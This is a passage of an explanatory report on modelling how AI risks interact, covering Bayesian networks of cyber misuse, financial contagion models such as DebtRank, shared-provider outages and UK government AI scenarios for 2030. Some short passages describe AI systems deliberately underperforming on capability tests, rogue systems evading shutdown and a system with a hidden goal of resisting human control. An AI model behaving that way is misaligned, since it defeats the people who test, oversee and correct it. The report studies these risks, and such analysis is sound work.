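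Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, handle this by making AI capability a parent of the steps. They measure capability by the hardest task an AI system can complete on one of two hacking tests. They built nine such models, covering attacks from amateur phishing to espionage by a leading state. They drew the estimates for a world without useful AI from incident data and expert reviews. For one type of ransomware attack, nine cybersecurity experts then estimated how each number would change as AI systems completed harder tasks. Each expert had to make 50 estimates, so for the other eight models the team used a language model playing five different specialists.

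The best AI systems of October 2025 raised the expected loss in seven of the nine models and appeared to lower it in the other two, which cover espionage and ransomware against large companies. The apparent decrease may be partly an artefact, because the simulated experts tended to give narrower ranges than the original estimates and so cut off some of the largest losses. For the ransomware model that both human and simulated experts assessed, the human experts expected a much larger increase, sometimes more than ten times as large. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

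They also acknowledge that their network "cannot be used for arbitrary inference". For example, it can't calculate how success at one step changes the chance of success at a later step. It can estimate the chance that a whole attack succeeds, which was their aim, but it can't do all the updating that makes Bayesian networks attractive for studying interactions.

| | Jackson and colleagues | Murray and colleagues |
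|---|---|---|
| Question | Has AI made cyber risk intolerable? | How much would this type of attack cost in a year? |
| Main variables | AI abilities, attackers' methods, defences | Attackers, attempts, steps, damage |
| Sources of numbers | Tests, incident data, threat reports, experts | Incident data, hacking tests, human and simulated experts |
| Output | Probability of each risk level | A range of expected losses in dollars |
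| Stage reached | Illustrative phishing network | Estimates for nine types of attack |
| Risk domains covered | Cyber | Cyber |

### Whether the models join two domains

Neither approach has yet produced a model that joins two risk domains. Jackson and colleagues think Bayesian networks could help with biological weapons and other areas, but they began with cyber risk because it has more data. Murray and colleagues intend their procedure to cover all four risks specified in the EU Code, one scenario at a time. They don't claim that it works for more diffuse risks that build up through cascading effects, such as labour market disruption. Concentration of power is probably one of these diffuse risks. Touzet and colleagues found that earlier studies also tended to concentrate on a single domain.

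Murray and colleagues' nine models also omit some interactions within cyber risk. A higher chance of success doesn't attract more attackers in the models, although the researchers say we could expect it to. The models leave out how defenders respond. They also assume that attackers have full access to an AI system's abilities, so they can't show the effect of limits on access such as Anthropic's. The researchers suggest adding a factor for the chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards.

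Chaining models together may be the most promising way to join domains. One of the nine models covers criminals who steal passwords and sell them, and its final step is a rough estimate of the damage the buyers do. Murray and colleagues suggest replacing that step with their separate model of a ransomware attack. An analyst could link domains in the same way, with a cyberattack model that ends with the theft of a restricted AI system and a biological risk model that starts from that theft. Cyber specialists would estimate the chance of theft, biologists would estimate the danger with and without it, and someone would have to check that both groups assumed the same AI system and the same thief.

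In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues identify another link between domains, which is that the same assessment mistake can affect all of them. All such models depend on tests of what an AI system can do. If the testers don't try hard enough, or the system deliberately underperforms, every risk estimate will be too low.

The earlier example shows how much this could matter if the capability jump is replaced with a 20% chance that the tests have missed a dangerous ability. A cyber team and a biology team that trusted the tests would each report a risk of 2.5%, and multiplying their answers would give about a 0.06% chance of both catastrophes happening. The true figure would be 3.25%, roughly 50 times higher. To correct this error, the two teams would need to agree on how far to trust the tests.

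### Tables that grow too quickly

If a capability jump and a cyberattack can both affect biological risk, the table for biological risk needs four probabilities, one for each combination of the two. A third yes-or-no cause would raise that to eight. In general, a yes-or-no node with *k* yes-or-no parents needs 2ᵏ probabilities. Ten parents require 1,024, and if all 23 other subdomains could affect one subdomain, its table would need more than 8 million. No expert could estimate that many probabilities, and most of the combinations would never have happened.

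A common remedy is to assume that each cause has its own separate chance of producing the effect. This is the "noisy-OR" rule:

P(effect) = 1 − (1 − leak) × (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × …

Each *p* is the chance that one of the causes present would produce the effect by itself. The leak is the chance that the effect happens because of something outside the model. With ten causes, the model now needs 11 numbers instead of 1,024. Suppose a hacking campaign has a 30% chance of leading to the theft of an AI system, a disloyal employee has a 20% chance, and the leak is 5%. With both causes present, the chance of theft is about 47% (1 − 0.95 × 0.7 × 0.8).

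Murray and colleagues use this kind of rule where an attacker has several ways in. They set the leak to zero for simplicity and acknowledge that they may have missed some routes. The leak represents unlisted causes, as "all other problems" did in the fault-tree experiment, so setting it to zero neglects those causes even more than the students did.

Like pairwise cross-impact scores, the noisy-OR rule fails when causes have much more effect together than separately. If a stolen AI system alone and a laboratory alone each gave someone a 1% chance of making a biological weapon, the rule would give about 2% for someone with both, when the real figure might be 30%. An analyst who suspects such a combination has to enter its probability in the table directly, so the rule works best for fairly simple interactions. The analyst also has to add a separate rule to represent a safeguard that cancels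 a cause.

Another remedy is to group causes. If ten causes act through two intermediate nodes with five parents each, the three tables need 32 + 32 + 4 = 68 probabilities. But this assumes that only the state of each group affects the outcome. If one intermediate node is "weak security", then once security is weak, the outcome has the same probability whether the cause was an unlocked laboratory or an unpatched server.

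### Loops and time

A standard Bayesian network can't contain a feedback loop. If attacks affect access to AI and access affects attacks, each node is a parent of the other, and the calculation has no starting point. The network therefore can't represent some of the interactions that critics of taxonomies care about most, including competition between developers and the cycle of attacks and restrictions in the cross-impact example.

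The usual solution is to give each variable a separate node for each period. Access in January affects attacks in February, which affect access in March, and no arrow points back in time. Suppose the chance of widespread attacks in the next period is 60% if access is open and 10% if it is restricted. The chance that access is restricted in the period after that is 80% if attacks were widespread and 20% if they were contained. If access starts open, the chance of widespread attacks is 60% at first, then 32%, then about 40%, and eventually settles near 38%. Even then, any single future could still alternate between widespread and contained attacks.

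Modeling the variables over time takes many more probabilities. Three yes-or-no variables in a network without loops need at most 7. If each variable depends on all three in the previous period, including itself, the network needs 24 probabilities for the step from one period to the next, plus 3 for the start if the variables start out independent. Those 27 are enough for any number of periods, but only if the strength of the links never changes, which is a bold assumption when AI systems improve every few months. If the links can change at every step, ten steps take 243 probabilities. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* points out that the uncertainty grows with the number of estimates.

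The analyst also has to choose how long each period lasts. Murray and colleagues use a static network covering one year, which they consider pragmatic given how little data they have. That may be adequate for ransomware losses, but a network with yearly periods would put the entire 19-day ban on Anthropic's models, from release to reopening, in a single period, and so couldn't represent the loop. Weekly periods could, but experts would then have to estimate how a week of restrictions changes the chance of an attack the following week.

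## Network models of systemic risk

Banks owe each other money, so economists who study banking crises have had to build models that allow for loops. Some researchers want to study AI risk in a similar way. "Systemic risk" here has its financial meaning, not the EU AI Act's.

On this view, an assessor should start from the institutions that depend on AI and on each other. For example, a hospital might book its operations with software that relies on one company's AI model, which runs in another company's data centre. An assessor using a taxonomy might ask how badly a cyberattack would hurt the hospital, while one using a network model would also ask who else would have to stop work on the same day. *Lessons from complex systems science for AI governance* proposes more generally that researchers analyse AI systems, their development and their surroundings as complex systems, in which large-scale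 patterns can emerge without anyone designing them.

### Eisenberg and Noe's payment model

Eisenberg and Noe (2001), in *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems*, asked how much each firm would actually pay if a group of firms owed each other money and some couldn't pay in full. The nodes of their network are firms and the links are debts. *Clearing Payment Vector*, a set of teaching notes, lists the model's three rules:

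- No firm pays out more than it has.
- A firm's shareholders get nothing until it has paid all its debts.
- A firm that can't pay in full pays each creditor in proportion to what it owes them.

These rules give an equation for each firm's payment:

pᵢ = min(Lᵢ, eᵢ + Σⱼ πⱼᵢ pⱼ)

Here Lᵢ is everything firm *i* owes, eᵢ is the money it has from outside the network, and πⱼᵢ is the share of firm *j*'s debts that it owes to firm *i*. The firm pays its whole debt or, if it has less than that, everything it has. A set of payments that satisfies the equation for every firm at once is called a "clearing payment vector".

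Suppose A owes B $100 million, B owes C $80 million and C owes A $50 million. A has $20 million of outside money, B has $5 million and C has none. Even if C paid in full, A would have only $70 million, so A defaults and pays B that amount. B then has $75 million, so it defaults too and pays C all of it. C can now pay its $50 million in full, so the calculation stops.

A would have defaulted whatever the others did, while B defaulted only because A did. B also absorbed most of the loss. It received $30 million less than A owed it, but passed on a shortfall of only $5 million.

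Eisenberg and Noe proved that a clearing vector always exists and that, under mild conditions, there is only one. The conditions rule out cases such as two firms that have no money and owe each other $100 million. Both firms could pay the same amount, anything from zero to $100 million, out of what they receive, so there are many clearing vectors. A later paper with almost the same title, *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems* (2022), assumes that nobody pays anything when no firm has outside money, and proves that every system then has exactly one clearing vector.

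In the model, a firm passes on losses only when it defaults. If A had paid B $80 million, B could have paid C in full, and the model would show no effect on C. But B would have had only $5 million left instead of $25 million, so C would have been relying on a weaker firm.

### DebtRank

Battiston, Puliga and colleagues (2012), in *DebtRank*, count this weakening as well as outright default. Their nodes are financial institutions, and the impact of bank *i* on bank *j* is:

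Wᵢⱼ = min(1, amount *j* has invested in *i* ÷ capital of *j*)

Capital is a bank's cushion against losses, so an impact of 0.5 means that the failure of *i* would use up half of *j*'s capital. Each bank has a level of distress from 0 (none) to 1 (default). At each step, a bank that has just become distressed passes on to each other bank its own distress multiplied by its impact on that bank. It does this only once, though it can still receive more distress afterwards.

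Take three banks, X, Y and Z, with $10 billion of capital each. Y has lent $5 billion to X and $3 billion to Z. Z has lent $2 billion to X and $4 billion to Y. X has lent $6 billion to Y. If X defaults, distress spreads as follows:

| Step | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 + (0.3 × 0.2) = 0.56 | 0.2 + (0.4 × 0.5) = 0.40 |

At step 2, X's default costs Y half its capital and Z a fifth. At step 3, Y and Z pass some of their distress to each other. The process then stops because each bank passes on distress only once, which prevents the model from counting the same loss repeatedly.

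The last stage weights each bank by its share of all the lending, which is 30% for X, 40% for Y and 30% for Z. The DebtRank of X is the weighted distress it causes in the others:

(40% × 0.56) + (30% × 0.40) = 34.4%

X's default therefore puts about a third of the network's value at risk, although neither Y nor Z defaults. A model that counted only defaults would show no contagion. If each bank had only $5 billion of capital, losses on the same loans would wipe out both Y and Z, and X's DebtRank would be 70%, the highest it could be.

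Battiston and colleagues applied DebtRank to the 22 largest borrowers from the US Federal Reserve's emergency lending during the financial crisis. The average DebtRank rose from 0.08 early in the crisis to 0.52 at its peak, when many of the banks could each affect more than 70% of the network's value while holding less than 10% of its assets. The correlation between a bank's assets and its DebtRank was less than 0.4, so size was a poor guide to importance. Battiston and colleagues suggest that regulators should worry about banks that are "too central to fail" as well as those that are "too big to fail".

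These results are less reliable than they look. The amounts the banks had lent each other were confidential, so Battiston and colleagues used the banks' shareholdings in one another instead. They also increased each bank's vulnerability in the model as its market value fell, so DebtRank was bound to rise as share prices collapsed. They describe the network as a proxy for the real one and the exercise as an illustration of what someone could do with data on the real exposures.

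### Ten firms and one provider

In both models, failure spreads from one institution to the next. Institutions can also fail together because they all depend on the same supplier. The Bank of England's *Operational resilience in a macroprudential framework* treats links between firms separately from common technologies whose failure affects many firms at once.

Suppose ten payment firms each have a 1% chance a year of a serious outage. In one case, each runs its own systems and the outages are independent. In the other, all ten rely on a single AI provider and go down only when it does.

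| | Ten independent firms | Ten firms with one provider |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given firm fails | 1% | 1% |
| Expected number of failures | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 9.6% | 1% |
| Chance that all ten fail | 1 in 10²⁰ | 1% |

An inspector who visits the firms one at a time will find a 1% annual risk of an outage at each, whether they run independent systems or share a provider. Outages are less frequent with the shared provider, about once a century instead of once a decade. But when the provider fails, all ten firms stop at once, so customers can't pay through another of them, as they nearly always could if the firms were independent.

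How much a shared provider increases expected harm depends on how harm grows with the number of firms that are down at once. If harm grows with the square of that number, so that ten simultaneous outages do 100 times as much harm as one, the shared provider makes expected yearly harm about nine times as great.

Even if only 0.1 points of each firm's 1% annual chance of failure come from the shared provider, and the other 0.9 from its own faults, all ten will still fail together in at least one year in a thousand. An analyst who estimates each firm's own reliability carefully but guesses at the risk from the provider will have little idea how often they all fail together.

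It can still be reasonable for a firm to choose the popular provider. If that provider fails only 0.1% of the time, every firm becomes ten times as reliable, though an outage at all ten firms at once is still far more likely than with independent systems. A backup provider helps if it is really separate. If both providers fail independently 1% of the time, all ten firms lose both 0.01% of the time. But if half of each provider's failures come from a cloud company that they both use, the firms lose both at least 0.5% of the time.

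DebtRank would miss all of this if the analyst drew only the loans between the ten firms, since there might be none. Adding the provider as an eleventh node, with an impact of 1 on each firm, fixes the problem, but the analyst may not know that the provider exists. In 2024, an incident at the software company CDK disrupted car dealers across the United States. Insurance Business' *Cloud to chaos as cyber aggregation reshapes underwriting agenda* describes CDK as widely used but relatively obscure, and notes that insurers can't always see such dependencies when they write a policy.

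### The Financial Stability Board's warning

The Financial Stability Board (2026), which coordinates financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, published a letter on 31 August from its chair, Andrew Bailey, to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors. Bailey said the most immediate concern about frontier AI models is their effect on cyber risk. According to ABA Banking Journal (2026), he wrote that AI could change the speed and economics of cyber risk and so undermine confidence in markets, "especially due to highly concentrated third-party service providers". He asked firms to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies".

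The example of the ten payment firms shows why AI and concentration are worse together. If better hacking tools doubled every chance of an outage, ten independent firms would still almost never fail together, but ten firms that share a provider would all fail in 2% of years instead of 1%.

The letter also asks firms to be able to rebuild critical systems from "bare metal", or empty machines. Martin (2026), in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*, compares this with a scenario in Britain's National Risk Register in which attackers overwrite the data on financial firms' hard drives. Restoring the systems could take years, and the attack could cascade into a bank run if people no longer trusted their account balances and rushed to withdraw their money.

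People can spread a failure even where no contract connects the parties. The 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel distributor, set off a run on petrol stations that made the effects much worse (Federal Reserve, 2022). A map of who supplies whom would not have shown that panic buying could worsen the disruption.

In his letter, Bailey gives a warning and asks for action, but he does not measure how much banks depend on any AI provider. Martin reports a rise in the number of software fixes from companies such as Microsoft, but no widespread exploitation of the newly disclosed flaws by the start of September. A paper from the BIS, the Basel institution that serves central banks, leaves open whether the latest cyber-capable models will help or harm resilience overall, since defenders can use them too. The Financial Stability Board's chair also worries about the stock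 market, where optimism about AI has pushed up prices and investors who have borrowed to buy shares could make a crash worse. AI could therefore strain the financial system's computers and its markets at the same time.

### Four levels of AI systemic risk

*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) applies the financial idea to AI more broadly. It divides AI systemic risk into four levels by where the failure arises.

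| Level | Example | How well a network of institutions captures it |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | Employers, lenders and content moderators all rely on one biased language model | Well, if the model is a node |
| Several models | Models trained on similar data make the same mistake during market stress | Poorly, because the firms may share no supplier |
| Model and platform | A recommendation system optimizes for engagement and creates echo chambers | Partly, because users' reactions feed back into it |
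| Model and institution | Predictive policing turns past bias into decisions about where to send officers | Poorly, because the institution keeps working while it does harm |

The last column, an assessment of the fit with models like DebtRank, is not part of the original scheme. The second level is the hardest to draw as a network. Two banks could buy from different AI companies, use different clouds and still sell the same shares at the same moment because their models learned from similar data. To find this link, someone would have to test the models side by side.

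Hacker and colleagues also criticize the EU AI Act for presuming that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities when its training takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. This threshold might miss a smaller model embedded in critical infrastructure but catch a huge model that few people use. Training computation measures a model's size, but its importance in a network depends on who relies on it. Similarly, a bank's assets were a poor guide to its DebtRank.

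Hacker and colleagues test their definitions against three examples (large-scale discrimination, false statements by AI models, and environmental effects), which helps to decide what should count as systemic. The paper doesn't show that any AI model is too central to fail, or estimate how likely failure is to spread from one level to another.

### Indicators from ecology

Ecologists also study systems in which what happens to each part depends on the others. In *The Ecology of AI Risk* (2026), Geist, Meyer and colleagues at RAND and elsewhere propose assessing AI with indicators from theoretical ecology. They illustrate the approach with three indicators derived from models of populations and ecosystems. The paper proposes what to measure and doesn't show how close today's AI systems are to any danger point.

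*Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) models AI agents that carry out cyberattacks as a population, which grows when successful attacks bring in resources and shrinks when defenders shut agents down. If the agents work alone, the population grows only when each agent is capable enough. If they collaborate, the population grows once it passes a critical size, even if no individual agent has become more capable.

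Suppose, with invented numbers, that defenders shut down 10% of the agents each week, and that each agent's weekly chance of starting another is 0.1% multiplied by the number of agents in the group. A group of 50 would start 2.5 new agents a week and lose 5, so it would shrink. A group of 200 would start 40 and lose 20, so it would grow. A safety team that tested only small groups would see them die out and might wrongly conclude that large ones would too. The paper therefore recommends enlarging the population gradually while testing how its abilities change. It calls its account of how cyber capability grows with the number of agents a toy model, and the size above which a group of real agents would grow remains unknown.

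### Whether the method transfers

In the DebtRank example, the impact of X on Y is 0.5 because Y lent X $5 billion and has $10 billion of capital. Two auditors with access to Y's accounts would get the same answer. The real figures may be secret, as they were for Battiston and colleagues, but a regulator can demand them.

Categories of AI risk have no equivalent of the loans and capital that network models of banks use to calculate how losses spread, so any number for the link between two categories, such as cyber offence and biological risk, has to come from someone's judgement.

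The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) contains the best-known map of this kind. Its nodes are 33 global risks, including cyber insecurity and the concentration of strategic resources and technologies. Its links are based on a survey of more than 1,300 people from business, government, universities and other organizations. Each respondent was given ten risks chosen at random and, for each one, picked up to five others that it would be likely to trigger. In the 2025 edition, the Forum left out any link that fewer than 25% of respondents had chosen.

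That threshold is fairly low. Someone who picked five of the other 32 risks at random would choose each of them about 16% of the time. About 390 people would have considered each risk, enough to keep chance variation down to a few percentage points. But the count measures how many respondents chose a link, not how severe they think the effect would be. If 60% of respondents think one risk would slightly worsen another, that link looks stronger on the map than one that 30% think would be catastrophic.

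The threshold can also remove specialist knowledge. Suppose one respondent in ten understands both computer security and biology, and all of these specialists, but nobody else, think that a cyberattack could worsen an epidemic. Only 10% of respondents would choose that link, so it would be left off the map. The limit of five also means that a respondent who thinks a risk has eight serious consequences must leave out three.

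Lawrence and colleagues complained that the Forum's maps show only which risks people expect to occur together, and that the links are survey answers. The first complaint is slightly unfair to the current survey, in which respondents say what each risk would trigger, so it does cover cause and effect. The second still holds. An analyst could put the percentages into the DebtRank formula and get a precise-looking result for cyber insecurity, but it would be meaningless, because 25% of people agreeing that a link exists doesn't mean that 25% of something would be lost.

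The World Economic Forum says it includes the question to highlight relationships between risks and the potential for compounding crises. A survey is reasonable for this more modest aim, and the map may well suggest links that deserve investigation.

Network models therefore transfer to AI much better when the nodes are institutions than when they are risks. Links between institutions, such as a bank's contract with an AI provider or that provider's dependence on a cloud company, are matters of fact. The analyst still needs a substitute for capital, and time might work. If a hospital can operate with paper records for 24 hours, a 12-hour outage uses up half of that time, and the hospital's distress would be 0.5.

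Network models can represent some of the links between cyber capability, biological risk and concentrated power. The 2020 attack on Brno University Hospital spread from a computer network to surgery and virus testing, and researchers could measure the delays at each step. The shutdown of an AI provider could be modeled in the same way. The approach doesn't fit links that involve neither a supply contract nor a failing institution, such as a person getting knowledge from an AI model to make a pathogen, or a leader using AI to escape democratic control. It also mostly doesn't fit an AI provider's growing political influence.

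The shared-provider calculation also treats outages as random. Attackers would concentrate on a shared provider, as thieves would on the only company with a dangerous model, so the provider's risk of an outage might be well above 1%.

### The missing data and who holds them

A useful network of AI dependence would need at least the following information.

| What an analyst would need | Who has it |
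|---|---|
| Which organizations use which AI models, and for what | AI providers, software resellers and the organizations themselves |
| Which cloud companies and data centres each AI provider relies on | AI providers and cloud companies |
| How long each critical service can run without its AI, and whether it can switch | Banks, hospitals and utilities, if they have tested this |
| When past outages happened and who lost service | Cloud companies, AI providers, their customers and some regulators |
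| Whether different models fail on the same inputs or to the same attacks | Developers and government testing institutes |

No single organization is likely to have all of this. An AI provider may know that it sells to a software company without knowing that the company's product schedules surgery. A hospital using that product may know the software company but not which model the company uses. Insurers are in a similar position with cyber risk. The Geneva Association (2023), an insurance industry research body, points out that governments, infrastructure operators and technology companies have data and knowledge they could share with insurers.

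Financial regulators are probably the furthest ahead. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires banks to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers, and the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* describes cyberattack stress tests and a new set of rules for critical outside providers. Researchers writing for the Dallas Fed note that some technology companies serve hundreds of financial institutions. A regulator could add a question about AI models to records like these without building a new system. Hospitals and power companies would need something similar, because a bank's register won't show that the bank's AI provider also serves them.

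Companies have good reasons to keep the information private. A full map of who depends on whom would help competitors, and it would be even more useful to an attacker looking for the provider whose failure would do the most damage. Regulators may therefore have to hold the map and publish only summaries. Disclosure can otherwise come too late, as it did in banking. Details of the Federal Reserve's crisis loans became public only after Bloomberg News went to court for them, and by then they were useful mainly to historians and researchers.

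Customers of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 may already have some of the most useful data. Anthropic had to suspend both models in June 2026, so every customer had to switch to another model, go back to an older one or stop. A survey could measure how many had a substitute, how long switching took, and how many switched to the same model.

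## Scenario methods

A survey of Anthropic's customers could show who depended on its models in June 2026, but it would show much less about 2030, when those customers may be using other companies' models for work that nobody does today. Supporters of scenario methods think this problem affects most interactions between AI risks. If analysts don't know what AI will be able to do or who will control it, any number they give for the effect of one risk on another will be close to a guess. They would do better to describe a few coherent futures and follow the risks through each one.

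The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) uses scenarios for situations of deep uncertainty, in which people don't know the range of possible outcomes. The office argues that more data or calculation can't remove this uncertainty. Each scenario describes a whole future, including its politics and economy. Murray and colleagues instead use "scenario" to mean a single type of attack, with a probability at each step.

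### Morphological analysis and the UK scenarios

The office made its first set of scenarios in 2023, in a hurry, to inform the AI Safety Summit that Britain held that November. Its main tool was morphological analysis, in which analysts list the possible states of several factors and remove the combinations they judge inconsistent. The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) describes the steps:

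1. Staff and outside experts listed 27 uncertainties, such as market structure and the level of AI misuse, and grouped them into five factors: capability, access, safety, use and geopolitics.
2. They gave each factor two extreme outcomes for 2030, which makes 2⁵ = 32 combinations.
3. They tested every extreme against every other and removed the combinations that seemed particularly implausible or incoherent. This left 13.
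4. Experts voted for the most diverse and interesting ones, and the office settled on five.
5. Staff wrote a story for each of the five and put back the detail they had removed in step 2.

The office admits that the two extremes are an "unrealistically binary simplification", but without them it would have had far too many combinations to compare.

Analysts consider interactions between factors in the consistency check in step 3. Five factors with two extremes each give 40 pairs to test. If the analysts decide that the two extremes in a pair can't occur together, they can remove every combination that contains both, which is 8 of the 32. A few judgements can therefore shorten the list a lot, but a single mistaken one can remove a quarter of the possible futures.

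Open access to AI models can coexist with concentrated power. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights are published, for example, but much of the power remains with companies that own large data centres. Analysts would wrongly exclude such cases if they ruled out the combination on the grounds that anyone can use an open model.

Analysts using this method only have to decide whether two states can exist together. Unlike cross-impact scoring, the check doesn't record which state favours the other or how strongly. When the analysts write the story, they have to explain how a combination comes about.

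For the June 2026 update, the office made job losses a separate factor from the use of AI. It now scores six factors from 1 to 5: capability, distribution and access, security, adoption, labour displacement and global cooperation. These scores allow 15,625 combinations, of which the office describes five. It doesn't estimate how likely any of the five is, and it expects the real future to mix elements of several.

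### Cyber misuse, loss of control and power in two futures

In the Open Frontier scenario, open-weight models nearly match closed ones by 2030. Most businesses choose the open models because they are cheaper and need less computing power. The leading developers lose much of their market value in 2028, and cuts in investment hold back safety research.

Criminals and governments can easily remove the safeguards from open models, and they use the models for hacking campaigns that would take people weeks. Operators sometimes lose control of their own AI systems through misalignment, sabotage or failures that spread from one AI agent to another. Some of these rogue systems gather resources, evade attempts to shut them down and cause service outages.

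In this future, many companies compete and middle-sized countries depend less on the United States, but power is still uneven despite wide access to models. Chinese systems have become the default in most of the world outside the US and Europe, and China uses other countries' dependence on them to gain influence.

There may also be a feedback loop. State cyberattacks raise international tension, conflict in East Asia restricts the supply of computing power, and the shortage pushes more businesses towards open models, which attackers can use too. The office describes each development but doesn't claim that the cyberattacks lead to the conflict, so the reader has to add that link.

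Take-Off describes nearly the opposite situation. From 2029 the best AI systems outperform experts at almost every mental task. Developers have stopped publishing the weights of their models, partly to prevent misuse and partly to stop rivals from stealing them. The leading American companies have merged into a partnership with the US government, which uses the best systems first and gives close allies limited access months later. A measure against misuse has therefore helped concentrate power, as with Anthropic's restricted models but on a much larger scale.

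In one scenario, the US and China are in an AI arms race because each fears that even a small lead would let the other disable its defences through cyberwarfare. The Americans therefore dismiss warnings about their leading system and give it control of critical infrastructure. During training, the system picked up a hidden goal of resisting human control. Most people who are supposed to check AI decisions now approve them automatically, which gives the system still more freedom.

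This sequence would be hard to see in a list of separate risks. Fear of cyberattacks leads to haste, which leads to a loss of control. Because access is limited, one flawed system matters more than it would if there were many competing ones. The partnership has less power than it seems to, because the system it relies on is working against it.

A Bayesian network could include most of these links, but someone would have to assign a probability to each one. The story makes the links easy to follow but doesn't show that any of them is strong. For example, the office provides a plausible reason why an arms race would lead people to ignore warnings, but the story doesn't include an estimate of how often they would.

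### The categories inside the scenarios

The 2026 "Security" factor covers both whether AI systems stay under control and how well malicious people can exploit them. Take-Off gets the lowest score, 1, mainly because its leading system is out of control, even though outsiders would find that system hard to misuse. Transformation Economy, a future of mass unemployment, gets 4 although open models still help attackers a great deal. A reader who compares only the scores can't tell which of the two problems has improved. In 2023 the office put misuse under "use" instead of "safety", so the boundary between categories has also moved between editions.

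The scenarios therefore have some of the same weaknesses as a taxonomy. Merging two risks into one factor hides the relation between them, as in the Repository's subdomain 4.2. The full stories make up for much of this, but not for readers who look only at the charts.

The choice of scenarios can also suggest a link that nobody has established. The table compares the scores for openness and safety in both sets.

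| Scenario | Set | Openness of access | Safety or security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 2023 | 5 | 1 |
| AI "Wild West" | 2023 | 5 | 2 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 2023 | 1 | 5 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 2023 | 1 | 4 |
| AI Disappoints | 2023 | 1 | 4 |
| Open Frontier | 2026 | 5 | 2 |
| Slow Burn | 2026 | 3 | 4 |
| Augmented Growth | 2026 | 3 | 5 |
| Take-Off | 2026 | 2 | 1 |
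| Transformation Economy | 2026 | 1 | 4 |

In the 2023 set, open access always comes with poor safety and controlled access always comes with good safety. An official who tested a policy against all five scenarios would not have tested it against unsafe AI controlled by a few companies, or against safe open models. The scores don't show whether the office ruled those combinations out as incoherent or the experts preferred others. In the 2026 set, Take-Off fills the first gap, but there is still no scenario in which open models are safe.

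The same thing happened in *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, a project by the European think tank CFG that also used morphological analysis. The team began with nine yes-or-no factors, which make 512 combinations. They then left out every future with powerful open-weight models but no large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely" but because futures with misuse are more relevant to policy. That is a reasonable way to choose what to worry about, but a reader of the finished scenarios could easily conclude that open models always lead to disaster.

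CFG also chose its nine factors to be as causally independent as possible, so that each would add something new. It dropped computer security at AI companies because security matters mostly through its effects on other factors, such as whether stolen models spread and whether China catches up. Critics of taxonomies want to study this kind of interaction. Such effects can still appear in a story, but the grid no longer prompts anyone to consider them.

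One of its consistency checks also relies on an unstated assumption that the leading developer is American. The team ruled out a world with no international agreement in which one developer is at least a year ahead of everyone else and the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one. Those two conditions conflict if the front-runner is American, but they can both be true if it is Chinese.

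The Government Office for Science explains some of the choices behind its scenarios. They assume that the UK government does nothing new, so that officials can test their own policies. Most of the experts it consulted in 2023 thought that government action would be needed to limit the risks and secure the benefits, so it left out largely benign futures. In 2026 it added the Augmented Growth scenario for balance. Because the scenarios assume no new action, they also omit the side effects of new British policies, including any risk trade-offs, until someone adds them.

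### A survey that rated conditions one at a time

Kilian and colleagues tried to combine a much larger grid with expert judgement. Koessler and Schuett count the study as cross-impact analysis, but Kilian and colleagues describe it as a version of morphological analysis. They divided the future of AI into 14 dimensions, such as the speed of progress, who develops advanced AI first and how countries compete. Each dimension has three or four possible conditions. They report 47 conditions and 15,116,544 combinations.

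Those two figures don't match. The multiplication they print has four dimensions with four conditions and ten with three:

4⁴ × 3¹⁰ = 15,116,544

The number of conditions is then (4 × 4) + (10 × 3) = 46. The results table and list of definitions also contain 46. The discrepancy is probably a counting error and has little effect on the findings.

AI researchers, risk analysts and members of online forums were asked to rate each condition. There were 79 sets of answers about likelihood and 42 about impact, reported on scales from 0 to 1. A sudden jump to superhuman AI got the highest impact rating, 0.88, followed by an AI arms race at 0.86 and AI systems that seek influence at 0.84. The condition rated most likely, at 0.78, was that the US or Europe would develop advanced AI first.

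The likelihood ratings aren't probabilities in the usual sense, because the ratings for three mutually exclusive outcomes add up to more than 1. The ratings for when advanced AI could arrive were 0.42 for under 20 years, 0.66 for 20 to 40 years and 0.43 for more than 40 years, a total of 1.51.

The ratings for pairs of conditions have a more serious problem. Kilian and colleagues told people to rate each condition independently, then averaged the ratings for each pair. Human-level AI had a likelihood of 0.51 and a competitive race towards it had 0.55, so the pair got 0.53. But two things can't be more likely to happen together than the less likely one is to happen at all. If the ratings were probabilities, the chance of both could be anything from 6% to 51%, and would be about 28% if the two were independent.

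The experts in the survey were not asked how one condition would affect another. The average for a pair would be the same whether the first condition made the second certain, made it impossible or had no effect on it. Asking about every pair of conditions from different dimensions would have taken 981 questions, which may explain why averages were used instead.

They also report 1,120 pairs after removing redundant ones, although 46 conditions make only 1,035 pairs unless the order counts.

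Finally, an algorithm sorted the pairs into four groups with similar scores, which became the four futures. The most dangerous, Emergence, combines an arms race, a sudden jump in capability and AI that seeks power. The algorithm grouped these largely because people had given them all high scores for impact, although many people's accounts of AI risk also link them, and they may well cause one another.

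The correlations in the study have a similar limit. For example, the ratings for things that might speed up AI had a strong negative correlation (−0.9) with those for international governance. This shows only how the two sets of answers varied together. Faster AI development might weaken governance, but people could give the same answers without believing that.

"Dominant risk" is one of the 14 dimensions, and its three conditions are misuse, system failures and structural risks. Each complete combination includes only one of these conditions, so the grid has no separate combination for a future in which misuse and system failures make each other worse.

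The survey still usefully shows what worried this group in 2022, and the grid could help people imagine combinations they would otherwise have missed, but the survey isn't evidence about how strongly AI risks interact.

### Simulation games

In a simulation game, players take the roles of governments and companies. Their decisions produce the interactions between risks, so nobody has to write these down in advance.

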